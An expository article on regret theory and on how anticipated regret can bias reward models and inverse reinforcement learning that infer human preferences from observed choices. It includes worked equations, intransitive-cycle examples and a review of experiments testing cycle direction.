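# Regret aversion as a confound when inferring human preferences from observed choices

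## How preferences are inferred from choices, and where anticipated regret comes in

Anticipated regret is the expectation, when choosing, of feeling bad if a rejected option turns out better. Since the early 1980s, economists have included it in theories of how people decide under uncertainty. It can also be a problem for the many AI systems that learn what people want from their choices, because a choice made to avoid regret can look just like one that expresses what the person values.

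Suppose a salesman offers a shopper a five-year breakdown policy on a washing machine, at a price well above what the insurer expects to pay out. She could afford a repair, and she would not have missed the cover if he had said nothing. But now that he has offered it, she imagines the machine flooding the kitchen in its third year and herself remembering that she said no, so she buys the policy. In *The Impact of Regret on the Demand for Insurance*, Braun and Muermann (2004) describe this regret as it is felt after a large loss, when an underinsured person is "kicking oneself". Now suppose that a shopping assistant learns her preferences from her purchases. The obvious inference from this one is that repair bills matter a great deal to her, so the assistant starts adding cover to her flights, phone and hire cars.

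### Utility and what a choice reveals

Decision theorists describe such a case with a few standard terms. A state of the world is one way that chance may fall, and it fixes the outcome of every option at once. In the state where the machine breaks down in year three, buying the policy leads to a free repair and declining it leads to a bill. A utility function, written $u$, is a numerical scale of how much a person values each outcome taken by itself. The expected utility of an option is the probability-weighted average of its utilities:

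$$EU(A) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,u(A_s)$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ and $A_s$ is the outcome of option $A$ in that state. Expected utility theory says that people choose the option with the highest such average.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the expected-utility calculation with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Getting wet has a utility of 0, staying dry while carrying an umbrella has 5, and staying dry without one has 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain. Leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If the three utilities are 2, 4 and 8 instead, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. Choices under uncertainty therefore depend on how far apart the outcomes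 are in value as well as on their ranking.

That dependence lets an observer work backwards from choices to values. The observer can fix the scale by setting "wet" at 0 and "dry with free hands" at 10. A walker who takes the umbrella at a 60 per cent chance of rain must then value "dry with an umbrella" at 4 or more, and if she leaves it at home when the chance is 40 per cent, she must value it at 6 or less. More choices at other odds would narrow the range. Economists use the term revealed preference for the general idea that people's choices disclose their preferences, so an observer need not ask about them. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938.

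Some economists hold that a preference is nothing more than a pattern in choices. On that view, the shopper prefers having the policy, since she bought it, and the assistant has made no mistake about her. The assistant can be mistaken only if a person's values are distinct from her choices and help to cause them. Researchers who study learning from human feedback generally take this second view, and treat a person's values as a hidden quantity that an algorithm has to estimate.

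### Learning a reward function from choices

A reward model is a function, fitted to human choices or judgements, that scores outcomes or behaviour for an AI system to optimise. The usual way to build one starts with pairs. Developers show people two chatbot answers, or two clips of a robot at work, and record which of the two each person prefers. They then look for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. To do this they need a formula that turns scores into probabilities, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

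$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r(A)$ is the score of $A$. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 73 per cent and a lead of two points about 88 per cent, so an observer who sees people pick $A$ over $B$ 73 times in 100 will put $A$ one point ahead. The fitting procedure minimises a loss that adds up, over all recorded pairs, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the option the person actually picked:

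$$\text{loss}(r) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that this loss has no definite value until someone supplies the formula for $P$. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a family of methods for training AI systems on such comparisons.) The data alone do not determine the scores. Developers must first assume something about how people choose, whether or not they state the assumption.

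Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. Nobody needs to present pairs; the system watches what a person does and works backwards. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, set the method out in Bayesian terms. The learner begins with a range of candidate utility functions and a prior probability for each. It calculates how likely the observed actions would be if a given candidate were the true one, and shifts its belief towards the candidates that make the actions likely. For this it too needs a rule from values to actions, and the simplest rule in their paper makes the probability of an action proportional to

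$$e^{\alpha\,EU(\text{action})}$$

When $\alpha$ is zero, the person acts at random, and as $\alpha$ grows, they get closer to always picking the best action. With only two actions, this rule reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula, with $\alpha$ times expected utility as the score. In their standard forms, then, both methods are based on the assumption that people choose what is best for them, apart from random errors.

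A learner's human model is its assumption about how a person's values lead to choices. Evans and colleagues show why this assumption matters with an imaginary walker called Alice. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but just before she gets there she passes a doughnut shop, goes in and eats doughnuts. Another branch of the same doughnut chain was nearer to her starting point, so her walk makes little sense whether she preferred doughnuts or the café. A learner that allows only for random mistakes has to treat part of her behaviour as noise, but one whose human model includes temptation, a pull towards whatever is nearby that Alice fails to foresee, can infer that she values the café more and gave in on the way.

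### Anticipated regret as a confound

A confound here is a second cause of a choice, whose effect the learner attributes to the person's values. The shopper's purchase depended on both how much she minds a repair bill and how much she feared she would regret turning the policy down. An assistant with the standard human model accounts for only the first cause, so when she buys at a high price, it raises its estimate of how bad a repair bill is for her.

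The Bradley-Terry formula gives each option a score that stays the same whatever the option is compared with. Anticipated regret, however, depends on the pair of options being compared. The shopper dreads a breakdown without cover more because the salesman offered cover. If he hadn't, the same breakdown would have brought the same bill but no self-reproach. When a learner fits one score per option to choices like this, the scores absorb the effect of the comparison.

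More data will not remove this bias. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but anticipated regret may push the same person in the same direction every time she gets the same offer. Evans and colleagues warn that a learner that treats such systematic departures as random error can conclude that people do not want what they keep failing to choose. Their example is a daily smoker who wants to quit and regards each cigarette as regrettable. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values. Similarly, the shopping assistant's estimate may be good enough to predict whether its user will buy the next policy a salesman offers her. The error starts to cost her money when the assistant uses that estimate to choose among contracts she will never look at.

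The theoretical results of Braun and Muermann suggest that lowering every estimate of caution a little would not correct for regret. In the ordinary expected utility account, a risk-averse person who can choose how much cover to buy insures fully when the price equals the expected payout, and buys less as the insurer adds a margin. Braun and Muermann add a penalty for falling short of the best decision in hindsight, and find that it pulls people away from both extremes. They buy more cover than expected utility predicts when insurance is expensive and less when it is cheap. A learner that left out regret would therefore overestimate a person's caution in an expensive market and underestimate the same person's caution in a cheap one.

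Calling regret a confound assumes that the learner is meant to infer $u$, the value of outcomes taken by themselves. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, one of the founding papers of regret theory, suggests that money alone may not fully describe what a person gets from a decision, and that someone may knowingly give up some of it to avoid regret. *Regulating Consumer Demand in Insurance Markets* (2010) argues that many odd insurance purchases are probably mistakes, while others may help people manage anxiety and regret. If the shopper's peace of mind was worth the premium to her, a learner that excluded it would misjudge her preferences.

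### Motives that resemble anticipated regret

*The use of crying over spilled milk* (Zeelenberg, 1999), a psychologist's review of whether regret is rational, defines regret as the negative emotion people feel when they realise or imagine that their present situation would have been better if they had acted differently. People can anticipate this emotion, so regret can influence a decision before anything has gone wrong. Experienced regret comes afterwards. A man who declined insurance last year, had to pay for a new motor and now insures everything he owns is acting at least partly on experienced regret, though he may also be anticipating more regret.

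Disappointment also compares what happened with what might have happened, but the comparison is with better luck under the same choice. A fully insured householder whose kitchen floods may be disappointed that the pipe burst without blaming herself. Regret compares the outcome with what a different choice would have produced in the same state of the world, as when an uninsured householder whose pipe has burst realizes she would have been better off with insurance. Zeelenberg adds that people typically feel responsible for what they regret but not for what disappoints them.

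Risk aversion requires no comparison with a rejected option. Someone who would rather have 50 euros for certain than toss a coin for 100 euros or nothing may get less from the second 50 euros than from the first. That difference is part of the shape of $u$, which the learner is meant to infer. Risk aversion and regret aversion can also favor opposite choices. A person may buy a lottery ticket, a risky purchase, to avoid the regret she would feel if her usual numbers came up in a week she did not play.

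Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, with both measured from a reference point such as what one owns today. A man with ample savings who turns down an even chance of winning 120 euros or losing 100 is probably showing it. He compares each outcome with what he has now, and need not think about what the other option would have brought.

People may also choose what they can later justify to others. Braun and Muermann mention a policyholder who, after an accident, would have to explain why he had not bought more insurance. They count this as regret, along with the feeling itself, but anticipated regret in the strict sense covers only the feeling. They also use "regret averse" broadly, for anyone who gives regret any weight. In regret theory, regret aversion means more narrowly that one large shortfall against the rejected option weighs more than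 several small shortfalls that add up to the same amount.

### Regret as a measured quantity

Statisticians and computer scientists also use "regret" for quantities that involve no emotion. Under the statistician Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, from the early 1950s, a decision maker works out the most that each option could fall short of the best available option in any state, then picks the option whose worst shortfall is smallest. The walker's utilities are 2 for wet, 4 for dry with an umbrella and 8 for dry with free hands. Her worst shortfall is 4 if she carries the umbrella, on a dry day, and 2 if she leaves it behind, on a wet one. Under the rule she should therefore leave it, even if rain is 90 per cent likely, because the rule takes no account of probabilities. At that probability, carrying the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4 against 2.6.

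In machine learning, regret usually means the amount by which a system's results fall short of a benchmark. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), for instance, uses the term for the return a robot loses by acting on a wrongly inferred reward instead of the one it would have inferred under correct assumptions. A reward learner that ignores how the emotion of regret affects people's choices can therefore infer the wrong reward and have high regret in this technical sense.

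The use of "regret" most likely to cause confusion comes from reward learning itself. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed that people compare two segments, or short stretches of behaviour, by judging the segment regret of each, which is how far it falls short of optimal behaviour. Suppose an agent loses one point for every step it takes until it reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both lose two points, so a reward model that only adds up the points within each segment rates them equal. But the agent that walked away is now four steps further from the goal than the one that walked towards it, so its segment regret is 4 and the other's is 0.

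When outcomes depend partly on chance, Knox and colleagues measure the quality of each decision separately from the luck that followed, so segment regret can differ completely from the emotion of regret. Someone who buys a lottery ticket at bad odds and wins has positive segment regret but nothing to feel sorry about. If the shopper had sensibly declined the policy and the machine had then flooded her kitchen, her segment regret would have been zero, but she might have regretted her choice for weeks.

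## Regret theory: its equations and the cycles it predicts

Regret theory is a mathematical account of how anticipated regret affects choice. Three versions appeared independently in 1982: Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, a paper on "nontransitive measurable utility" by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, and "Regret Theory" by the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden. Sugden (2015), in *The history of 'Regret Theory'*, recalls that Loomes asked him, during a tea break at the University of Newcastle, why economists treat transitivity as an axiom of rationality. (Preferences are transitive if a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.) Sugden answered that he saw no real justification for it, since Savage's minimax regret rule was a consistent way to reason and could still produce cycles. Some time later, Loomes read the experiments of the psychologists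 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky and sketched a theory that used regret to explain many of their results. He and Sugden started writing in April 1981 and learned of Bell's and Fishburn's work only at a late stage.

### The rule for choosing between two options

The theory compares two options one state at a time. Suppose that in state $s$ option A brings outcome $a_s$ and option B brings $b_s$. A function $\Psi$ (psi) turns each such pair into a number, positive if the comparison favours A and negative if it favours B. A person chooses A over B when the probability-weighted sum of these numbers is positive:

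$$A \succ B \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \sum_s p(s)\,\Psi(a_s, b_s) > 0$$

A sum of zero means indifference. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, place three restrictions on $\Psi$. The first is skew-symmetry, $\Psi(a,b) = -\Psi(b,a)$, so that whatever counts for A in a comparison counts equally against B. An outcome compared with itself then scores zero, and any state in which both options bring the same outcome drops out of the decision. The second restriction, increasingness, is that $\Psi(a,b)$ rises when $a$ is a larger sum of money. The third is regret aversion, the extra weight of one large shortfall over the small ones that add up to it. In symbols, for any three sums of money $x > y > z$,

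$$\Psi(x,z) > \Psi(x,y) + \Psi(y,z)$$

A special form of the theory separates the value of the outcomes from the effect of comparing them:

$$\Psi(a,b) = Q\big(u(a) - u(b)\big)$$

Here $u$ is the utility function, and the regret function $Q$ converts the utility difference $d$ between the chosen and the rejected outcome into its weight in the choice. Skew-symmetry becomes $Q(-d) = -Q(d)$, so the values of $Q$ for gains determine its values for losses. The person is regret averse if $Q$ is convex for gains, meaning that it gets steeper as $d$ grows, so doubling a difference more than doubles its weight.

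If $Q$ is a straight line, $Q(d) = kd$ with $k$ positive, the rule turns back into expected utility:

$$\sum_s p(s)\,k\,\big(u(a_s) - u(b_s)\big) = k\,\big(EU(A) - EU(B)\big)$$

This means that a person can feel regret often and still choose as if she never felt it. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, start from a function $f(d)$ for the regret that a person expects when the rejected option turns out better by $d$. Choosing A spares her the regret of having chosen B but exposes her to the regret of having chosen A, so her decision depends on $f(d) - f(-d)$. Suppose her regret is proportional to what she missed, and she takes no pleasure in having chosen well. Then $f(d)$ is $d$ for positive $d$ and zero otherwise, so the difference is $d$ and $Q$ is a straight line. In this theory, anticipated regret distorts an observer's estimate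 of $u$ only if it is out of proportion to the shortfall.

### A cycle in numbers

Take three equally likely states and three options with these utilities:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.33 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.33 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.33 |

Expected utility theory implies indifference among all three. Let $Q(d) = d^{1.5}$ for gains and $Q(-d) = -Q(d)$ for losses. A difference of 1 then has a weight of 1, and a difference of 2 has a weight of about 2.83.

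Between A and B, A is ahead by 2 in the first state and behind by 1 in each of the others. The weighted sum is (2.83 − 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.28, so she chooses A. Between B and C, B is ahead by 2 in the second state and behind by 1 in the other two, so she chooses B by the same margin. Between C and A, C is ahead by 2 in the third state and behind by 1 in the other two, so she chooses C, completing an intransitive cycle.

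The cycle can occur without the tie in expected utility. If A's utility is 0.1 lower in every state, its expected utility falls below B's. She still chooses A over B, by about 0.10, because A's lead of 1.9 in the first state outweighs two deficits of 1.1. She also still chooses B over C, and C over A by more than before. An observer who inferred expected utility from these choices would rank A and B in the wrong order, and giving each option a single score could not explain all three choices.

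### Why the cycle runs in one direction

The reverse cycle would be B over A, C over B and A over C. A regret-averse person cannot show it with these options, whatever the probabilities of the three states. Loomes and colleagues prove this for every triple whose outcomes have the following order in the three states (they use the letters B and C the other way round):

$$a_1 > c_1 > b_1, \qquad b_2 > a_2 > c_2, \qquad c_3 > b_3 > a_3$$

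Suppose that someone did make the reverse choices. By the general rule, the sums for B against A, C against B and A against C would each be zero or more, and so would their total. Skew-symmetry allows the total to be written state by state as

$$\begin{aligned} &p_1\big[\Psi(a_1,c_1) + \Psi(c_1,b_1) - \Psi(a_1,b_1)\big] \\ +\;&p_2\big[\Psi(b_2,a_2) + \Psi(a_2,c_2) - \Psi(b_2,c_2)\big] \\ +\;&p_3\big[\Psi(c_3,b_3) + \Psi(b_3,a_3) - \Psi(c_3,a_3)\big] \end{aligned}$$

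Each bracket contains two small steps minus the large gap they add up to. Regret aversion makes every bracket negative, so the total is negative. If someone made all three reverse choices, the three numbers that sum to this total would each be zero or more, and the total could not be negative. So nobody who follows the theory makes all three reverse choices.

For the cycle in the worked example, every sign flips and the total is positive, as it would be if all three sums were positive. Regret theory allows this cycle but does not require it. A person may rank the options in a consistent order if one is much better for her or one state is much more likely. The theory rules out the reverse cycle, so experimenters can test whether the cycles they observe run in the predicted direction.

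### Preference reversals

In 1971 psychologists found that people often choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected. The economist Peter Wakker illustrated these preference reversals with a 97 per cent chance of \$4 and a 31 per cent chance of \$16. Most people choose the likely win, but most give the long shot the higher money value. If each gamble is worth exactly as much to someone as the price she gives it, transitivity requires her to prefer the long shot, because she priced it higher.

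Regret theory explains the reversal as a cycle among three options, the third being a sure sum of money. Bikhchandani and Segal (2021), in *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large*, quote a triple that Loomes and colleagues used. The payoffs are in pounds:

| Option | State 1 (30%) | State 2 (30%) | State 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Likely win | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Sure sum | 4 | 4 | 4 |

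Suppose that a person's utilities for £0, £4, £8 and £18 are 0, 10, 17 and 30, and that her regret function is again $d^{1.5}$. In a direct choice between the gambles, the long shot is ahead by 13 in the first state and the likely win is ahead by 17 in the second. She takes the likely win, since 0.3 × 70.1 is more than 0.3 × 46.9. Against the sure £4, the long shot is ahead by 20 in the first state and behind by 10 in the others. She takes the long shot, since 0.3 × 89.4 is more than 0.7 × 31.6, so it must be worth more than £4 to her. The likely win loses to the sure £4, because a lead of 7 with probability 0.6 counts for 11.1 and a deficit of 10 with probability 0.4 counts for 12.6, so it must be worth less than £4 to her. She therefore prices the long shot highest, although its expected utility is the lowest of the three (9, against 10 for the sure sum and 10.2 for the likely win).

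As with any such triple, regret aversion rules out the opposite reversal, in which a person chooses the long shot but puts a higher price on the likely win. This fits the experiments, where this reversal is much rarer than the other. But other theories can also explain the imbalance. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, who had helped to discover preference reversals, thought that people use different mental processes to price gambles and to choose between them. Sugden recalls that when Lichtenstein visited in 1983, she thought he and Loomes would have known better had they run experiments, and they ran their first the following year.

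Other critics suspected the way experimenters obtained prices. Usually a participant states the lowest price at which she would sell a gamble, and a random device then generates an offer. If the offer is at least her price, she receives it, and otherwise she plays the gamble. Under expected utility theory, she does best to state what the gamble is worth to her, because a higher price might make her miss an offer she would have preferred, and a lower one might make her sell for too little. Loomes and colleagues describe work by Karni and Safra and by Segal showing that this reasoning can fail even for people whose preferences are transitive, if they depart from expected utility in other ways. Holt raised a similar objection to paying participants for one task drawn at random. Reversals between prices and choices therefore cannot settle whether people's preferences cycle, and three direct choices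 without prices are a cleaner test.

### Insurance and lottery tickets

Regret aversion can also explain why the same person buys insurance and lottery tickets. Suppose her utility is proportional to money and $Q(d) = d^{1.5}$ as before. A ticket costs £1 and has a 1 in 100 chance of paying £100. Compared with not buying, the ticket puts her £99 ahead if it wins and £1 behind if it loses. The weighted sum is 0.01 × 985 − 0.99 × 1, or about 8.9, so she buys it. She also buys a £1 policy against a 1 in 100 chance of losing £100, because the sum is the same: the policy puts her £99 ahead if the loss happens and £1 behind if it doesn't. She would pay up to about £4.46 for either, more than four times the expected payout.

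In expected utility theory, a concave utility function, one that flattens out as wealth grows, explains the policy but not the ticket, while a convex one explains only the ticket. To explain both, the function would have to be concave over some amounts and convex over others. An observer who fitted such a curve to this woman's purchases would misdescribe her utility function, which is a straight line.

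The theory also has an explanation for the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices that conflicts with expected utility. In the first choice, most people prefer a sure \$1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of \$5 million, an 89 per cent chance of \$1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, most prefer a 10 per cent chance of \$5 million to an 11 per cent chance of \$1 million. The second choice differs from the first only in that both options have lost an 89 per cent chance of \$1 million, so expected utility theory requires the same preference in both. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan treat the gambles as independent of each other and show that the common answers imply

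$$Q\big(u(5) - u(0)\big) > Q\big(u(1) - u(0)\big) + Q\big(u(5) - u(1)\big)$$

which is regret aversion for those three sums. They also note that most people's answers agree with expected utility when the gambles appear in a table with the common 89 per cent in a column of its own. If people read that column as a single shared state, this is what regret theory predicts, because both options bring the same outcome there and the state drops out.

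### More than two options

When a person rejects several options, the theory needs a further rule for which of them she compares her outcome with. In Braun and Muermann's model, insurance buyers compare theirs with the outcome of the best decision in hindsight. A simple alternative is to add up the comparisons with every rejected option. Under either rule, a person's choice between two options can depend on what else is available.

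If we add an option D, with utilities of 3, 0 and 5 in the three states, to A and B from the worked example, the adding-up rule gives A a total of about 1.54 (0.28 against B and 1.27 against D) and B a total of about 2.17 (−0.28 against A and 2.45 against D). A person who chose A when there were only two options now chooses B, even though she would not pick D, which has by far the lowest total. D changes her choice because its utility is 0 in the second state, where B is at its best, and $Q$ magnifies B's lead of 5 there.

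Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, builds this dependence into the theory's axioms by letting the preference between any two options vary with the set on offer. The dependence is also relevant to the money pump, a standard objection to cyclic preferences. Someone with the preferences in the worked example who holds B would pay a little to exchange it for A, a little more to exchange A for C, and more again to exchange C for B, leaving her with the option she started with and less money. Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, show that under their extension of the theory such a person does not repeat the cycle forever and cannot lose all her money this way. Under the adding-up rule, for example, A, B and C tie at zero when she considers them together, so she has no reason to keep paying to exchange them.

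### Regret without cycles

Bikhchandani and Segal (2011) prove in *Transitive regret* that if people compare outcomes state by state and their preferences are transitive, they have the preferences of an expected utility maximiser. So no version of the theory that uses such comparisons can let regret affect choices while ruling out cycles.

Their 2021 paper contains a short argument for the case where people add up the comparisons, as in the general rule above. Take any three outcomes $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and three equally likely states, and build three options by rotating the outcomes:

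$$X = (x_1, x_2, x_3), \qquad Y = (x_3, x_1, x_2), \qquad Z = (x_2, x_3, x_1)$$

Comparing X with Y pairs $x_1$ with $x_3$, $x_2$ with $x_1$, and $x_3$ with $x_2$. Comparing Y with Z gives the same three pairs in a different order, and so does comparing Z with X. If a person prefers X to Y, she must therefore prefer Y to Z and Z to X by the same margin, which is a cycle. If she prefers Y to X, the cycle runs the other way. She escapes only if the margin is zero, and by skew-symmetry this means

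$$\Psi(x_1,x_3) = \Psi(x_1,x_2) + \Psi(x_2,x_3)$$

A person avoids every such cycle only if this equation holds for all triples of outcomes. If it does, we can take any outcome $o$ as a reference point and define $u(x) = \Psi(x,o)$. Then $\Psi(x,y) = u(x) - u(y)$, and the person maximises expected utility.

The 2011 theorem is more general because it allows any continuous way of combining the state-by-state comparisons and their probabilities, not just a weighted sum. The cycles therefore come from the comparisons themselves, and combining them in another continuous way would not remove the cycles.

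*Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"* (Chang and Liu, 2024) shows a flaw in the published proof. The proof's first step, Proposition 1, is that a person whose preferences are regret-based, transitive and continuous is indifferent between any two options that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. The paper constructs two preference relations that meet these conditions without the indifference. In the first, no option is at least as good as any option, even itself, so transitivity holds only because there are no preferences for it to apply to. In the second, each option is at least as good as itself but not as any other option.

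Both counterexamples leave different options unranked, so neither describes someone who can choose. The theorem assumes complete preferences, meaning that for any two options, one is at least as good as the other, but the proposition had omitted this assumption. In *Errata*, Bikhchandani and Segal accept the point and add completeness to the proposition. They had also not defined continuity. The proposition follows almost at once from the strong definition they had in mind, but in *Continuity and Monotonicity of Preferences and Probabilistic Equivalence* (2024) they prove it from a weaker one. The theorem still holds, and the counterexamples led only to the correction of a step in its proof.

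The theorem depends on what people compare. A gambler who loses at roulette may wish he had played craps, but he is unlikely to think of the particular roll he missed. *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2014) uses this example to motivate a model in which people compare each outcome with the rejected gamble as a whole. Preferences in that model can reflect regret and differ from expected utility while still being transitive. Finding no cycles among unrelated gambles therefore does not show that regret played no part.

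It is less clear how common cycles should be in important decisions. Bikhchandani and Segal (2021) show that if people weight their comparisons by probability and add them up, a single cycle implies others, both among nearly identical options and among options that are very far apart. They doubt that real people are so uniform. They find it plausible that the gap between £8 and nothing feels like more than two gaps of £4, but less plausible that a gap of £8,000 feels like more than two gaps of £4,000. They also expect people to think harder when the stakes are high. They conclude that experiments with gambles of less than \$50 do not establish cycles in insurance or investment. The regret function that Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan prefer has the opposite tendency, as it is nearly straight for small differences in utility and curves sharply for large ones. The axioms of regret theory are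 compatible with both views, so only data on large decisions could settle the matter.

### Correlation and transitivity

Cycles are closely related to correlation sensitivity, the dependence of a choice on which outcomes of the two options occur in the same state. In the worked example, a person chooses A, with utilities (4, 4, 2), over B, with (2, 5, 3). If B's outcomes are rearranged as (3, 2, 5), each still has a probability of one third, so B's expected utility is unchanged. But A is now ahead by 1 and 2 in the first two states and behind by 3 in the last. The weighted sum is (1 + 2.83 − 5.20)/3, or about −0.46, so she chooses B.

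Expected utility theory cannot explain this change, and neither can many of its rivals. The usual version of the theory, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, rests on four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third gamble does not change which of them a person prefers. Prospect theory and several other alternatives give up independence, but they still value each option by its own outcomes and probabilities, so rearranging the states does not change their predictions. *Correlation Made Simple* (Lanzani, 2023) proves that transitivity is the axiom to relax. The same framework covers salience theory, in which people give extra weight to states where the payoffs stand out. Sugden's axioms for regret theory resemble the ones from which Savage derived expected utility, but they also drop transitivity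 and strengthen some of the others.

The rotated options X, Y and Z show why regret theory must give up transitivity. All three give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, so a person who prefers one to another must be responding to which outcomes occur together, and that same response makes her preferences among the three form a cycle. Experimenters can therefore test for the effect by offering three options in pairs and checking for a cycle, or by keeping each option's probabilities fixed and changing which outcomes occur together.

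## Experiments that look for intransitive cycles

Experimenters have tested regret theory by asking people to choose between three options, two at a time, and counting how many intransitive cycles run in the direction the theory predicts and how many run in the opposite direction. Early counts strongly favoured the theory, but later ones, with better controls, mostly did not.

### The 1991 experiment

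Loomes and colleagues reported the best-known of these tests alongside their proof about the direction of cycles. They asked 200 people to choose between pairs of gambles, and never asked them to price one. Each person answered twenty questions, fifteen of which came from five triples of options, and each half of the participants saw a different set of five triples. One of the ten triples consisted of the long shot, the likely win and the sure £4 described earlier. The predicted cycle is to choose the likely win over the long shot, the sure £4 over the likely win, and the long shot over the sure £4.

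Each participant first drew a sealed envelope containing a ticket numbered from 1 to 100. Each question was a grid, with a row for each gamble and a column for each range of ticket numbers. After answering all twenty questions, the participant rolled a die to select one, opened the envelope and received whatever the chosen gamble paid for that ticket. The grid also showed what the rejected gamble would have paid for the same ticket, so participants could regret their choice. For most triples, the three questions were on the same sheet of paper, and people could go back and change their answers. This made it less likely that anyone would make cyclical choices because they had forgotten an earlier answer.

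The design removed the main objections to earlier work on preference reversals. Participants never stated a price, so the results could not come from a difference between pricing and choosing, or from the selling-price procedure that Karni, Safra and Segal had criticised. The design also answered Holt's objection that participants might treat the whole session as one large lottery, in which each of their twenty choices has a 1 in 20 chance of counting. A person who cycles in either direction chooses each of the three gambles once, so both cycles give her the same large lottery. If her preferences among such lotteries are transitive, she has no reason to favour one direction, and the two cycles should be equally common.

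They were far from equally common. A hundred people faced each triple, so these counts are also percentages:

| Triple | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted cycle | 16 | 14 | 28 | 23 | 19 | 15 | 13 | 20 | 8 | 13 |
| Reverse cycle | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

Cycles made up 14 to 29 per cent of the responses to each triple. The predicted cycle was more common than the reverse in all ten triples, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. Of the 200 participants, 98 cycled only in the predicted direction, 19 only in the reverse, 11 in both and 72 not at all. If the two directions were equally likely, a split as uneven as 98 to 19 would occur by chance less than once in ten trillion experiments. Still, a participant needed only one cycle in five triples to be counted among the 98. Across all triples,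 about 17 per cent of responses were predicted cycles and about 80 per cent were transitive.

Loomes and Taylor tested losses as well as gains in *Non-transitive preferences over gains and losses* (1992). *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty* (Birnbaum and Schmidt, 2008) lists it with the 1991 experiment among the studies whose evidence remains controversial. The dispute has been about whether the layout of the questions or random error, rather than regret, caused the cycles.

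### The layout of the questions

An event-splitting effect is the extra weight an outcome receives when its probability is displayed as two events instead of one. The 1991 grids could have produced such an effect. When the alternative was the long shot, the likely win's £8 prize filled two columns of 30 tickets each, because the long shot paid £18 in one and nothing in the other. When the alternative was the sure £4, the £8 prize filled a single column of 60 tickets. If the prize looks better in two columns than in one, a person may choose the likely win over the long shot but reject it for the sure £4 without feeling any regret.

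Birnbaum and Schmidt show that this could produce the whole cycle. They use a model in which each gamble has a single value, but that value depends on how many columns the gamble occupies. They apply it to the triple with the most predicted cycles, changing pounds to dollars. The long shot pays \$10 with a 40 per cent chance and \$3 otherwise, the likely win pays \$7.50 with a 70 per cent chance and \$1 otherwise, and the sure sum is \$5. With settings taken from earlier experiments, the model gives these values:

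| Question, as displayed in 1991 | Values | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot or likely win | 4.33 or 5.33 | Likely win |
| Likely win or sure sum | 3.79 or 5.00 | Sure sum |
| Long shot or sure sum | 5.01 or 5.00 | Long shot |

These choices form the predicted cycle. If all three questions kept the columns separate, the likely win would be worth 5.33, the sure sum 5.00 and the long shot 4.33, so there would be no cycle.

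Starmer and Sugden tested whether event splitting caused the cycles in *Testing alternative explanations of cyclical choices* (1998). They gave one group the original grids and another group grids that always kept the columns separate. A third group saw each gamble as a separate strip, with no shared columns to encourage comparison within a state. Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, gives their figures for the triple with prizes of £18, £8 and £4. With the original grids, 12.2 per cent of people made the predicted cycle and 2.2 per cent the reverse. With separate columns the figures were 11.1 and 3.3 per cent, and with strips the predicted cycle fell to about 9 per cent. Starmer and Sugden concluded that event splitting did not cause the cycles, but that people cycle more when the layout makes it easy to compare outcomes state by state. Regret theory predicts this if grids make regret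 easier to foresee.

Humphrey objected that the groups might have differed. One of the three questions was identical in the two kinds of grid, yet the group with separate columns chose the likely win significantly less often. If that group was more cautious, its caution could have hidden an event-splitting effect. He therefore had 80 people answer every version, using strips throughout and varying only how often the display split a prize. The percentages of predicted cycles were:

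| Prizes | Likely win split in one question only | Split in both | Split in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| £18, £8, £4 | 13.8 | 16.3 | 8.8 |
| £31.50, £14, £7 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 11.3 |
| £32, £15, £12.50 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 |

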